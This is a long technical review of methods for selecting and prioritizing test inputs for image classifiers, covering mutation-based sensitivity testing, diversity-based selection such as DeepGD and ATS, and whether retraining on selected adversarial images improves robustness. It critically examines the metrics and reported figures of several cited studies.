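A small ratio means the input is probably sensitive. The tester selects the input once $pr \leq \beta/(1-\alpha)$ and rejects it once $pr \geq (1-\beta)/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the accepted chances of the two kinds of error. If both are 5%, these limits are about 0.053 and 19.

Suppose the threshold is 10% and the margin is 5 percentage points, so that $p_1 = 0.05$ and $p_0 = 0.15$. Each mutant that changes the label divides the ratio by 3, and each mutant that keeps the label multiplies it by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12. One run might go as follows:

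| Mutant | Label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | changed | 0.333 |
| 2 | kept | 0.373 |
| 3 | changed | 0.124 |
| 4 | kept | 0.139 |
| 5 | kept | 0.155 |
| 6 | changed | 0.052 |

After the sixth mutant, the ratio is below 0.053 and the tester selects the input. If no mutant changed the label, the tester would reject the input after 27 mutants.

Rahman and Eisty set the threshold by running 100 mutants on the validation images and taking the average mutation score. They then run the test on a small random sample of the adversarial inputs until it has reached a decision on 90% of the sample, adding mutants if 100 are not enough. The number of mutants needed becomes the limit for the remaining inputs, and they discard any input still undecided at that limit. The inputs selected earliest rank first. The test therefore also determines how many inputs the tester selects, regardless of the budget.

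This makes the ranking coarser than one by the full mutation score. In the example above, no input can be selected before the third mutant, and every input whose label changed on the first three is selected at that point. All inputs are run on the mutants in the same order, so a large group may tie for the top of the ranking. That group can include both an image whose label changes on 95% of all mutants and one whose label changes on only 40%.

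The margin $\delta$ can also make the formula fail. Wang, Dong and colleagues tied $\delta$ to the scores of normal images, making it at most a tenth of the threshold, so $p_1$ was always positive. Rahman and Eisty set it to 5%. If they mean five percentage points, the formula works only for thresholds above 5%, because otherwise $p_1$ is zero or negative. In the earlier MNIST tests, the average mutation score of normal images was never above 3.9%, whatever the type or rate of mutation. Rahman and Eisty may have used more sensitive stand-ins, but they do not report their thresholds.

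### The experiment

Rahman and Eisty tested the method on four image classifiers, made by training ResNet-20 and VGG-16 separately on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They attacked each model with FGSM and JSMA, which gave eight pools of adversarial inputs, and ranked each pool with all three kinds of mutation, for 24 comparisons.

They adjusted the strength of the attacks by hand so that each pool contained both failures and passes. The table shows each model's accuracy on unaltered images and on the two pools.

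| Dataset | Model under test | Unaltered | FGSM | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ResNet-20 | 96.6% | 58.2% | 59.2% |
| MNIST | VGG-16 | 99.4% | 61.0% | 59.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | ResNet-20 | 89.6% | 69.4% | 71.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | VGG-16 | 92.7% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

They wanted accuracy to stay above 40% but fall by at least 30% from its level on unaltered images. None of the four Fashion-MNIST pools meets the second condition. Accuracy on them fell by 17 to 20 percentage points, and only about 25% to 30% of the inputs are failures.

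Rahman and Eisty compared their method with random selection, DeepGini and MaxP, which ranks first the inputs whose most probable class has the lowest probability. They also compared it with two neuron coverage rankings and with kernel density estimation (KDE) and distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA), which both score how much the model's internal activations for an input differ from those for the training data. Each method selected as many inputs as theirs had. Rahman and Eisty left out PRIMA, a 2021 method that mutates both the images and the model under test, although it is the method most similar to theirs.

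The experiment does not fully match the method's intended setting. Rahman and Eisty treat the model under test as a black box and say that attacks of this kind mainly need its predictions. But FGSM and JSMA both use gradients of the model they attack. A tester who can compute those gradients can also see the output probabilities, so they can use MaxP or DeepGini without training a stand-in. With access only to labels, a tester would have to generate the attacks against the stand-in, as in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, and the resulting pool of inputs might be quite different.

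Rahman and Eisty also do not report running times. In the MNIST tests by Wang, Dong and colleagues, a decision took about 74 mutants on average when the mutants were made by inverting neurons. If that is typical, ranking an input saves computation only when one run of the stand-in takes less than about a seventieth of the computation of one run of the model under test, even without counting the computation needed to train the stand-in.

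### How many failures the method found

The main measure is the fault detection rate (FDR), which Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *DeepGD*, define for a selection $S$ as

$$\mathrm{FDR}(S) = \frac{|F_S|}{\min(|S|, |F|)}$$

Here $F_S$ is the set of faults that the selection reveals, and $F$ is the set that the whole pool reveals. The denominator is the most faults that a selection of that size could reveal, so the rate lies between 0 and 1. If the pool reveals four faults, ten inputs that reveal all four score 4/min(10, 4) = 1. Three inputs score 1/min(3, 4), or about 0.33, if two fail because of the same fault and the third passes.

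In *DeepGD* and *CAFD* (2026), the faults counted by FDR are clusters of misclassified images with similar features. Rahman and Eisty describe no clustering and say only that they have the correct label for every input, which suggests that they count each misclassified image as a fault. If so, the FDR of a selection is the share of its inputs that fail, as long as the selection is no larger than the number of failures in the pool. For a larger selection, it is the share of the pool's failures that the selection contains.

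Rahman and Eisty conclude that their method consistently beats the others. The table gives the average rates over their 24 comparisons.

| Ranking | What it needs from the model under test | FGSM | JSMA | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxP | Output probabilities | 0.923 | 0.925 | 0.924 |
| DeepGini | Output probabilities | 0.902 | 0.923 | 0.912 |
| Learning-based testing | Labels | 0.935 | 0.886 | 0.911 |
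| Random selection | Nothing | 0.886 | 0.895 | 0.890 |
| KDE | Internal activations | 0.223 | 0.225 | 0.224 |

Learning-based testing had the highest rate in 12 of the 24 comparisons, but MaxP had a higher average. Its rate was on average about 0.02 higher than that of random selection, with individual differences ranging from −0.15 to +0.18. Learning-based testing beat random selection in 11 of 12 comparisons on FGSM inputs but only 5 of 12 on JSMA inputs.

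The detection studies would suggest a stronger result for JSMA, since its images had the highest average mutation score in the MNIST table above. The difference between detecting and ranking attacks may explain the discrepancy. JSMA stops as soon as the label changes, so its successes lie just beyond the boundary, while many of its failures may lie just short of it. If so, mutants would relabel both.

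The choice of mutation also changed the score by more than the average gain. For VGG-16 on MNIST with JSMA, the method scored 0.96 with inverted neurons, 0.83 with Gaussian fuzzing and 0.77 with switched neurons. A tester who sees only labels would not know in advance which mutation to choose.

In the reported figures, a method that uses only labels did about as well as DeepGini, which would be a useful result, but several of the figures cannot be right. For ResNet-20 on Fashion-MNIST with FGSM, one comparison gives random selection a rate of 1.058 and a method based on randomly switching off neurons a rate of 1.003, although no rate can exceed 1 by definition. Leaving that comparison out lowers the random average to 0.883 and hardly changes the average for learning-based testing.

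The comparison between methods has a larger problem. On MNIST with FGSM, ResNet-20 misclassified about 42% of the pool. For this case, in the comparison that used Gaussian fuzzing, random selection scored 0.87 and KDE scored 0.18. If the selection was smaller than the number of failures, random selection should score about 0.42, because about 42% of randomly chosen inputs should fail. It can reach 0.87 only if the selection contains about 87% of the pool.

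Suppose the pool has 10,000 images, of which 4,183 are failures, and every method selects 8,710. KDE leaves out 1,290 images. Even if all of them were failures, KDE would still select 2,893 of the pool's failures, a rate of 0.69, so a rate of 0.18 is impossible. Averaging over several selection sizes does not remove the conflict, and chance cannot explain it in a pool of thousands of images.

Counting fault types instead of misclassified images would not help either, because KDE covered the fault types almost as fast as possible in the same comparison. It is also odd that the method that switches off neurons and one of the coverage rankings have identical rates, to four decimal places, in eight of the twelve ResNet-20 comparisons, since two unrelated rankings would very rarely agree so exactly.

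If the random figures are right, the selections contain most of each pool and the method saves little running time. Otherwise, there is no reliable baseline for judging a gain of 0.02. Rahman and Eisty do not report the selection sizes, which would help to show whether the figures are right, or how many runs each average covers. The number of runs matters because training is partly random, which is why Weiss and Tonella (2022) ran each experiment in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* 100 times.

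### Whether the order helps

A ranking should also put failures near the front. Rahman and Eisty measure this with the APFD, rescaled as Feng and colleagues did for DeepGini. In a random order of $n$ inputs, the expected position of a failure is $(n+1)/2$, so the expected APFD before rescaling is

$$1 - \frac{n+1}{2n} + \frac{1}{2n} = 0.5$$

however many inputs fail. Rescaling leaves this value unchanged.

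Across the 24 comparisons, learning-based testing had an APFD between 0.494 and 0.505, with an average of 0.500, which is what a random order would produce. Rahman and Eisty nevertheless describe its APFD as significantly higher than that of the other methods. The method may still have chosen a good set of inputs, but testers could not use the order within that set to predict which inputs would fail.

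So many of the selected inputs may have failed that their order could make little difference to the score. If 95% of a selection fails, the APFD without rescaling must lie between 0.475 and 0.525. However, Rahman and Eisty say that they did rescale, and some of their other figures would be hard to explain otherwise, such as the 0.577 that one coverage ranking scored on a selection with a detection rate of 0.93. The random baseline is again puzzling, because it scored about 0.40 in three comparisons, much further from 0.5 than chance would allow with thousands of inputs.

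DeepGini also scored close to 0.5 in most of the comparisons. Weiss and Tonella never saw it score below 0.689 on unaltered and naturally corrupted inputs, and they argue that it should do well on adversarial inputs. Many attacks stop once a wrong class becomes slightly more probable than the correct one, which leaves the correct class with a high probability and gives the input a high DeepGini score. But Li and colleagues also found DeepGini's ordering close to random on three of their four adversarial pools, so its low scores here do not by themselves suggest an error.

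Ties in the sequential test are one possible cause of the APFD near 0.5 for learning-based testing. If many inputs enter the selection after the same mutant, their order within that group is arbitrary. Ranking the selected inputs by their mutation score over a fixed set of mutants would break most of the ties, but it would require running every selected input on all of those mutants. If the APFD still stayed near 0.5, the more likely explanation would be that sensitivity does not separate successful attacks from failed ones.

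## The case that a ranked selection becomes repetitive

DeepGini, the margin score and the mutation score all give an input a number that does not depend on which other inputs the tester has already chosen. If a tester has picked thirty fours that the model reads as 9, the thirty-first scores as high as it would have on an empty list. Some researchers therefore expect the top of a ranking to fill with near-copies. Their argument has four steps:

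1. The tester scores each input alone and then sorts the inputs by score, as Weiss and Tonella describe for DeepGini in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*.
2. Similar inputs tend to get similar scores, because a network usually gives nearly the same probabilities for two nearly identical images.
3. Failures come in clusters. Aghababaeyan and colleagues and Rahman and Eisty both take this idea from research on conventional software, where inputs that cause failures often lie close together.
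4. If a large cluster scores highly, its members sit side by side near the top of the list and can use up the budget.

Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026) state in *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs* that uncertainty-based scores favour inputs close to the boundaries between classes, and that many such inputs share similar characteristics. Inputs selected by these scores should therefore cluster near those boundaries.

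Similar inputs tend to get similar scores, but not always, since an attack works because a tiny change to an input can greatly alter the output. But attacks can also make a pool more repetitive. Running FGSM, PGD and JSMA on one image of a 4 may add three versions of it to the pool, all with the same wrong label. Aghababaeyan and colleagues expect diversity to help most with redundant pools, especially large sets of generated inputs, but they have not tested this.

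A cluster of inputs with similar scores crowds the top of the list only if it also scores higher than the other clusters. A DeepGini score does not depend on which classes the model confuses. An image that the model splits evenly between 4 and 9 scores 0.5, and so does one split evenly between 1 and 7, so equally uncertain images from different class boundaries mix in the ranking. An even split among three classes scores 0.67, so images from a region where three classes meet can rank above every image split between two.

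Zhang and colleagues tested whether a cluster of similar failures behaves like a single fault. For each of four datasets, they picked three clusters at random, retrained a model on 85% of one cluster, and tested it on the rest of that cluster and on the other clusters. On MNIST, retraining corrected an average of 67% of the held-out images from the same cluster but 21% of the images from other clusters. On film reviews, the figures were 79% and 16%. So a selection drawn from one cluster would leave most failures in other clusters uncorrected. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the number of inputs used for retraining, so the experiment does not show how quickly extra inputs from the same cluster stop helping.

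### A worked example

Suppose a pool of adversarial digits contains 100 failing inputs. In 60 of them the model reads a 4 as a 9, and these have the 60 highest scores. The other 40 belong to eight other fault types, such as a 7 read as a 1, with five inputs in each. The tester can use only 40 inputs.

| How the tester chooses the 40 | Failures | Fault types found, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 40 | 1 |
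| At random from the 100 failures | 40 | 8.4 on average |
| From each fault type in turn | 40 | 9 |

The random figure follows from the chance of missing all five inputs of a given type, which is

$$\frac{60}{100}\cdot\frac{59}{99}\cdot\frac{58}{98}\cdot\frac{57}{97}\cdot\frac{56}{96} \approx 0.073$$

With eight such types, a random choice misses about 0.6 of them on average.

The number of failures is 40 in every row, so it does not show the loss. APFD does not show it either, because the order makes no difference when every selected input fails.

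A tester with copied labels can realistically choose at random from the failures alone, because they can find out which inputs fail before selecting any. Forty examples of one error may not be very useful for studying the failures or for retraining.

The outcome depends on how the scores relate to the fault types. If the scores are unrelated to fault type, the top 40 is in effect a random draw, with about 24 fours and 16 other digits. If the fours have the lowest scores, the top 40 consists of the other 40 failures, which cover every fault type except the most common one, eight in all.

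A large budget also removes most of the problem. With 90 inputs, the ranking leaves out only ten failures, so it can miss at most two fault types. Finally, the sixty fours might fail for many unrelated reasons, in which case they would not be repeats, although a count of fault types would treat them as repeats.

### Choosing across decision boundaries

One remedy is to divide the budget among the boundaries between classes. *Multiple-boundary clustering and prioritization to promote neural network retraining* (2021) introduced a method of this kind, known as MCP:

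1. Run the model on every candidate and note its two most probable classes, in order.
2. Put inputs with the same two classes in the same order into one group. Each group is a boundary area, such as "9, with 4 in second place".
3. Within each group, put the inputs with the closest top two probabilities first.
4. Take one input from each group in turn until the budget runs out.

If the true class always has the second-highest probability in the worked example, the failures form nine groups. MCP takes four or five from each, so it finds all nine fault types. It requires only the output probabilities, not the correct labels.

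An even division of the budget cannot reach every group when there are more groups than inputs to select. For example, ten classes give 90 ordered pairs, which is more than a budget of 40 can cover. An even division also uses some of the budget on boundaries where the model rarely errs.

MCP was designed to supply enough examples near each boundary for retraining to redraw it. In tests on three models and 33 simulated testing contexts, it led to significantly better retrained models than the methods it was compared with, and it ran faster.

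### Choosing inputs with different outputs

MCP considers only two classes for each input. Adaptive Test Selection (ATS), from Gao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive test selection for deep neural networks*, compares the full set of output probabilities and checks each candidate against the inputs already chosen:

1. Run the model on every candidate and record its output probabilities.
2. Translate the probabilities into a fault pattern, a set of intervals that describes where the output lies in the range of possible outputs.
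3. For each remaining candidate, calculate how much of its pattern the chosen inputs do not yet cover.
4. Add a candidate that contributes a new pattern and about which the model is uncertain, then return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

Once the selection contains a 4 that the model classifies as a 9, another 4 with nearly the same probabilities covers nearly the same intervals and adds little. A 7 that the model classifies as a 1 adds much more. Unlike in an ordinary ranking, an input's score therefore falls as similar inputs enter the selection.

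The repeated comparisons in ATS take time. They also use only the model's outputs, so ATS treats two images as repeats when they produce the same probabilities, even if they do so for different reasons.

Gao and colleagues tested ATS on four models and four datasets, comparing it mainly with neuron coverage, and report that it was significantly better at finding failures and improving the model. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) reports that ATS also revealed more misclassifications than DeepGini. On that result, a tester could have chosen more varied inputs without finding fewer failures.

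### Searching for sets that are both uncertain and varied

DeepGD evaluates whole sets of inputs instead of adding one at a time. Its two objectives are the set's average DeepGini score and its geometric diversity, which is low when the images resemble each other. It measures resemblance with features from VGG-16, a network pretrained on ImageNet, so the tester needs only output probabilities from the model under test.

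Trying every possible set is out of the question, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate solutions and keeps the better ones:

1. Draw 700 random sets, each the size of the budget.
2. Take two sets and sort each by DeepGini score. Cut both lists at a random point, join the upper parts to form one new set, and join the lower parts to form another. Replace duplicates with random inputs.
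3. In a set due for alteration, find the 2% of inputs with the lowest DeepGini scores. Replace the half of them that contribute least to diversity with random inputs.
4. Score the new sets on both objectives, favour the better ones for survival, and return to step 2. Stop after 300 generations.
5. Discard any set that another set beats on both objectives. From the rest, choose the set closest to an imaginary ideal with the highest uncertainty and the highest diversity found.

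Steps 2 and 3 are customised versions of standard operations. With a budget of 100, DeepGD found 39.6% of the faults it could have found in a Fashion-MNIST model and 59.7% in a CIFAR-10 model. When Aghababaeyan and colleagues replaced either step with the standard operation, the rates fell to 31.0–32.5% and 49–54%. DeepGini alone reached 39% and 54%, so adding diversity as an objective brought no benefit without both customised steps.

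The main experiment covered six small classifiers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped misclassified images by their features and by their true and predicted labels, and counted each group as one fault. The table shows the average fault detection rate over the six classifiers.

| Method | 100 inputs | 300 inputs | 500 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGD | 47.3% | 58.2% | 72.0% |
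| MaxP | 44.2% | 55.8% | 70.2% |
| ATS | 42.5% | 54.0% | 66.5% |
| DeepGini | 42.3% | 53.7% | 67.8% |
| Random selection | 11.8% | 20.7% | 30.8% |

DeepGD had the highest rate, or tied for it, in all 18 combinations of model and budget, but its lead over the next-best method was often small. When Aghababaeyan and colleagues repeated the search ten times, the standard deviation was between 0.8 and 2.1 percentage points, about as large as many of the leads. The consistency across combinations is therefore better evidence for DeepGD's advantage than any single result.

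These figures count against a strong version of the skew argument. Rankings by uncertainty found more than twice as many distinct faults as random selection, mainly because the models labelled at least 82% of the images correctly, so most randomly selected images were passes. With 100 inputs, MaxP found between 30 and 55 faults, depending on the model. No ranking by uncertainty was nearly as repetitive as the worked example, which found only one type of fault.

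A milder skew is still possible. On one small MNIST network, DeepGini found 28 faults with 100 inputs, while MaxP found 41 and DeepGD found 42. The published tables do not show whether DeepGini's selection was more repetitive or contained fewer failures, because the misclassification counts are in a separate replication package.

The diversity of the selections offers more direct evidence. DeepGD had the highest geometric diversity in all 18 combinations, as expected, because it maximises that measure. Among the other methods, ATS came second in 12 combinations and DeepGini came last in 11, which suggests that DeepGini's choices tend to resemble each other more. All of these selections came from ordinary test images, not adversarial ones.

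### What DeepGD added to retraining

Aghababaeyan and colleagues also retrained each model after adding 300 selected images to its training data. They measured accuracy on the original test images and on a larger set made by shearing, rotating, zooming, blurring and changing the brightness of those images. The altered set is the fairer test because the original test images include the 300 used for retraining. Altered copies of those 300 made up at most 3% of the altered set.

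On the altered images, accuracy rose by an average of 8.8 percentage points with DeepGD, 7.5 with ATS, 7.3 with MaxP and 7.1 with DeepGini. DeepGD had the largest gain on every model. Aghababaeyan and colleagues also expressed each gain as a share of the maximum, the gain from retraining on every altered image. That share was 38.0% for DeepGD and between 30.4% and 32.3% for the other methods.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from the selected images. Aghababaeyan and colleagues undertrained some of the models to leave room for improvement. Their LeNet-5 labelled 87.9% of MNIST test images correctly, whereas a LeNet-5 in Zhang and colleagues' study reached 98.7%. More training on the original data alone might therefore have raised accuracy too.

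This is more likely given that, for the same LeNet-5, adding 300 images chosen by DeepGD produced 97% of the gain on the original test set that came from adding all 10,000 images in that set. Aghababaeyan and colleagues do not report results for retraining with no new images or with 300 random ones. The comparison favours DeepGD over the other rankings, but without those baselines it does not show how much any of them contributes to the gain.

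The search took between 200 and 850 seconds, while DeepGini and MaxP took about five. Aghababaeyan and colleagues consider this acceptable because people take far longer to label images. That reason does not apply to adversarial inputs with copied labels, although the search may still be short compared with retraining.

### How later tests rated the three methods

Newer methods outperform all three. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of 15 metrics, those designed for retraining, including MCP, guided it less well than others did.

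*Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) contains the most relevant later test of ATS. It compared several methods on eight combinations of dataset and model, with a budget of 20% of the candidates, and scored how quickly each selection covered the available fault types. ATS scored between 62 and 86, where higher is better. The paper reports that only its own method, NSS, beat random selection in every combination, so ATS did not reliably find more varied errors than random selection, even though it was designed for variety. ATS also took longer than DeepGini.

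Abbasishahkoo and colleagues left ATS out of their experiments because newer methods had consistently outperformed it and because it was among the slowest. They tested DeepGD, which two of them had helped develop, against CBD-based selection, a new method that also combines uncertainty with diversity. CBD-based selection uses the first tenth of the budget for the most uncertain inputs, then works down the uncertainty ranking and accepts an input only if it makes the set more varied. To measure variety, it uses a model trained on images and text to match each image with ten concepts, such as objects, and calculates how evenly the set covers them.

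The comparison also included each component separately. Uncertainty here means the gap between the model's two highest probabilities, which can be calculated without the correct label. After fine-tuning the model on each selection, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues measured the gain in accuracy on held-out images as a share of the gain from fine-tuning on every candidate. The table shows their results averaged over the budgets they reported.

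| Dataset | Uncertainty only | Diversity only | DeepGD | CBD-based selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 55% | 36% | 57% | 79% |
| CIFAR-100 | 29% | 24% | 33% | 52% |
| ImageNet | 16% | 15% | 22% | 38% |

DeepGD beat the uncertainty ranking in 13 of 17 combinations of dataset and budget, but only by two to six percentage points on average. Diversity alone did worse than uncertainty alone on all three datasets. The results support adding diversity to a ranking of likely failures, but not replacing the ranking with diversity.

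The individual figures vary so much that small differences between methods mean little. On CIFAR-10, the gain from the uncertainty ranking fell from 73% of the maximum to 47% as the budget grew from 5% to 20%. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues attribute such drops to forgetting, in which a model starts to misclassify images it had previously learned. The pools again contained ordinary images, and the gains are in clean accuracy.

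DeepGD was also too slow to run in full on ImageNet. The usual 300 generations would have taken more than 80 days, so Abbasishahkoo and colleagues ran only ten. Choosing the largest selection still took about 65 hours, compared with 70 seconds for the uncertainty ranking and 154 seconds for CBD-based selection. The shortened search may partly explain DeepGD's low ImageNet score.

### The directed-testing reply

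One reply to the whole argument, suggested by Wang and colleagues' case for directed testing, is that a tester who skips inputs that are likely to fail for the sake of variety finds fewer wrong answers.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues argue that counting wrong answers overstates the number of faults found. They compare two test sets of equal size. In the first, 70% of the inputs fail, but several of the failures are nearly the same. In the second, only 40% fail, each because of a different fault. They consider the second set the better test, as engineers would if the failures came from bugs in a conventional program.

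The overstatement can be large, as their own models show. The CIFAR-10 ResNet-20 was 86% accurate on 10,000 test images, so it misclassified about 1,400, and they estimated that it had 177 faults. That is about eight misclassifications per fault. The same calculation gives about 21 for the SVHN model.

The disagreement comes down to what a second example of the same fault is worth. Suppose the tester values each fault once, however many inputs reveal it. If $S_k$ contains the selected inputs that could reveal fault $k$, and input $i$ fails with probability $P_i$ independently of the others, the expected number of faults found is

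$$\mathbb{E}[\text{faults}] = \sum_k \Big[ 1 - \prod_{i \in S_k} (1 - P_i) \Big]$$

If several inputs each have an 80% chance of revealing the same fault, the first one chosen adds 0.8 to the expected number of distinct faults found, the second adds 0.16 and the third about 0.03. An input with a 30% chance of revealing a new fault therefore adds more than a second near-copy with an 80% chance of failing. Near-copies also tend to fail together, so the second adds even less.

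This answer depends on the clusters being real faults. DeepGD selects inputs with varied VGG-16 features, and the clusters counted as faults are largely built from the same features, so the method and the measure are not independent. Aghababaeyan and colleagues respond that clusters of misclassified images look very different from clusters of the whole test set, and that their earlier experiments linked each cluster to a separate cause. A measure built on other features would be a stronger check.

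Repeats can also help a tester repair the model. Zhang and colleagues corrected two-thirds of the held-out images in an MNIST cluster after retraining on most of the cluster, rather than on just one image from it. A second example of the same fault adds nothing to a count of faults, but it adds as much as the first to a count of misclassifications. Its value for retraining probably lies somewhere in between.

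## The case that only the retrained model counts

A tester can find out how useful a second example of the same fault is by retraining the model with it and checking whether the model improves. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, want researchers to judge every testing method this way. An earlier survey defined machine learning testing as any activity designed to reveal bugs. Ghamizi and colleagues add the condition that someone could use those bugs to improve the model.

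Ghamizi and colleagues start from how common errors are. Users accept a classifier as long as its error rate stays within some limit, so finding one more error proves little. Errors are also easy to produce, because any image that a model misclassifies has many others close to it that the model misclassifies for the same reason. Engineers repair a network by training it on more data, often on the failing inputs themselves, and some of those inputs help more than others. On this view, the number and variety of failures in a selection matter only if the selection produces a better model. Ghamizi and colleagues would not accept a substitute measure merely because it correlates with accuracy, since the correlation may be spurious or misrepresent the size of the improvement.

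### What thirty papers measured

To see how researchers judge their methods, Ghamizi and colleagues collected 86 papers from 2018 to 2022 and examined the 30 that appeared in leading software-engineering venues. In 21 of them, the researchers did not try to improve the model. In 19 of those 21, they introduced ways to generate new test inputs and judged these methods by how much the inputs raised coverage. The other nine papers aimed at better clean or robust accuracy. None measured whether retraining helped with ordinary corruptions such as blur or changes in brightness.

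Twenty-two papers used only undefended models, which have had no adversarial training or similar protection. Two used weakly defended models, and the remaining six appeared before defended models were publicly available. Ghamizi and colleagues describe the 22 as evaluating improvements in robustness on undefended models, although by their own count only four or five papers tried to improve robustness. The concern about undefended models is still reasonable, because attacks succeed more often against them and almost any training on attacked images will help them. Test methods and repair methods therefore both look better than they would on a defended model.

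### Checks for a retraining experiment

Ghamizi and colleagues list ten hazards, and the table shows the five most relevant to claims about retraining. An epoch is one pass through the training data. Data augmentation means training on random variations of the images, such as crops and rotations.

| Hazard | In the nine papers that retrained | Recommended check |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked seed images | Seven evaluated on the images they had altered for retraining | Make retraining inputs from training images and keep the test set for evaluation |
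| Extra epochs | Seven had no control for them | Train on the original data for the same number of extra epochs |
| No augmentation in retraining | Six used none | Augment the data in every run |
| Weak attacks | None used the strongest available | Measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack |
| No adversarial training | None tried it | Compare the method with adversarial training and try combining them |

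A seed is an image that a tester alters to make a new one. If the seeds come from the test set, a model retrained on the altered images has in effect seen that set, so its accuracy there overstates how well it handles unseen images. A retrained model may also improve simply from the extra epochs of training, as the undertrained models in the DeepGD experiments may have done.

### The repair experiment

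Ghamizi and colleagues then tested how much these hazards matter. They took six pretrained CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, one undefended and five adversarially trained. They measured each model's clean accuracy on 1,000 test images, robust accuracy on AutoAttack versions of the same images, and accuracy on 1,000 corrupted images.

They fine-tuned each model for 40 epochs. In the guided runs, they kept half of the training set and, from the other half, only the 10% of images that a score selected. The scores were neuron coverage, DeepGini, first-order loss and likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA). First-order loss uses gradients to estimate how much further an attack could raise the loss. LSA is high when an input's internal activations are rare in the training data. For adversarial fine-tuning, they also trained on PGD versions of the images, made with 10 steps and an ε of 8/255. The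 unguided run used adversarial fine-tuning without selection.

The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The names of the defended models are those of their developers.

| Model | Before | Unguided | Neuron coverage | DeepGini | LSA | First-order loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 36.6% | 23.8% | 20.1% | 7.0% | 9.8% |
| Engstrom | 49.3% | 54.2% | 47.2% | 47.0% | 46.9% | 43.6% |
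| Carmon | 59.5% | 57.8% | 50.4% | 51.0% | 44.7% | 52.6% |
| Rebuffi | 66.6% | 54.5% | 50.6% | 44.0% | 21.7% | 48.8% |
| Gowal70 | 66.1% | 64.8% | 63.8% | 66.2% | 63.3% | 5.1% |
| Gowal28 | 63.4% | 62.2% | 57.0% | 57.6% | 63.9% | 58.7% |

Guided training left the model less robust than unguided training in 22 of 24 comparisons. Ghamizi and colleagues write that adversarial training always achieved the best improvement, but DeepGini did better on Gowal70 and LSA did better on Gowal28, each by less than two percentage points, or fewer than 20 of the 1,000 images. Unguided fine-tuning also lowered the robust accuracy of four of the five defended models, so not fine-tuning those models would have worked about as well or better.

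Training evidently broke down in two of the first-order loss runs, so their results provide little evidence about selection. After those runs, the undefended model and Gowal70 labelled only 9.2% and 11.3% of unaltered images correctly, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

For the undefended model, the comparison between repair methods depended on the attack. Under FGSM, the model scored 67.9% after repair with neuron coverage and 68.9% after unguided repair, so the two methods looked equally good. Under AutoAttack, the scores were 23.8% and 36.6%. The PGD results were also misleading. After unguided repair, the model scored higher under PGD (85.0%) than under FGSM, although PGD is normally the stronger attack, so PGD was probably missing adversarial inputs.

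The runs without adversarial fine-tuning show why extra epochs need a control. Fine-tuning with images selected by DeepGini raised the Engstrom model's clean accuracy from 87.0% to 88.6%, but the same number of epochs on the full original training set raised it to 93.5%. On all six models, the highest clean accuracy after fine-tuning came from a run that didn't use a selection score.

These runs also produced a result in favour of selection, which Ghamizi and colleagues do not discuss. On four of the five defended models, ordinary fine-tuning preserved more robust accuracy with images selected by neuron coverage than with the full training set. The Carmon model's robust accuracy fell from 59.5% to 6.6% with the full set, but only to 57.2% with the selected images.

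Some of the largest effects came from leaked seeds, which are used both to make the new inputs and to evaluate the model. Ghamizi and colleagues repeated the guided adversarial fine-tuning on four models with this leak. With DeepGini, Gowal28's robust accuracy appeared to be 96.2% instead of 57.6%. With neuron coverage, the Carmon model's appeared to be 62.7% instead of 50.4%, which would have made a loss look like a gain.

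### Whether selection caused the losses

The experiment is better evidence for the checks than for the claim that guided selection harms robustness. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If the guided runs kept half of them and added a tenth of the rest, they used 27,500 distinct images, while the unguided run could use all 50,000. Ghamizi and colleagues say they made sure every model trained on the same amount of distinct data, but do not explain how. They also did not include a run with a randomly chosen tenth, which would have shown whether the scores or the smaller training set caused the losses.

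Ghamizi and colleagues may also have reversed the DeepGini score. In a separate test, they divided each evaluation set into 40 random groups and compared each group's score with the model's accuracy on it. A useful score should be higher where accuracy is lower, but DeepGini was higher where accuracy was higher on every set of unaltered or attacked images, with correlations as high as 0.97. This would happen if they had used the sum of squared probabilities without subtracting it from 1. If they did the same in the repair experiment, they trained each model on the images it classified most confidently instead of least confidently.

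DSA, the distance-based form of surprise adequacy, worked as intended in that test, with correlations between −0.79 and −0.96 on unaltered and attacked images. The repair results do not include DSA, even though it tracked errors more consistently than the other scores.

### When full adversarial training costs too much

One reply to Ghamizi and colleagues is that a tester may lack the resources for adversarial training on every image. If the description of the training sets is literal, their unguided run attacked far more images than the guided runs did. When resources are limited, the relevant comparison is between a good selection and a random one of the same size.

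In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 network on every image but attacked only a quarter of each batch, favouring images whose correct class scored close to its nearest rival. Its robust accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack was 40.3%, compared with 38.0% when they attacked every image and 30.2% when they chose the quarter at random. Choosing images whose gradients pointed in the same direction as the batch average gave only 32.2%, so the benefit depended on how they chose the images.

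The researchers describe training time as nearly halved, but it fell by only 22%, from 256 minutes to 199. They also planned to use AutoAttack but report only PGD results. Their network with full adversarial training was less robust than the one Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017, which had a robust accuracy of 45.8%, so a better-tuned baseline might have beaten the selection.

In *The Easy Path to Robustness*, Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025) reduced the training set itself. They measured how strongly the loss responded to small changes in each image, averaged this over ordinary training, and kept the images with the lowest values. Adversarial training on the 20% of CIFAR-10 selected this way gave 38.7% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 36.3% for a random 20%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 19.9% and 14.1%.

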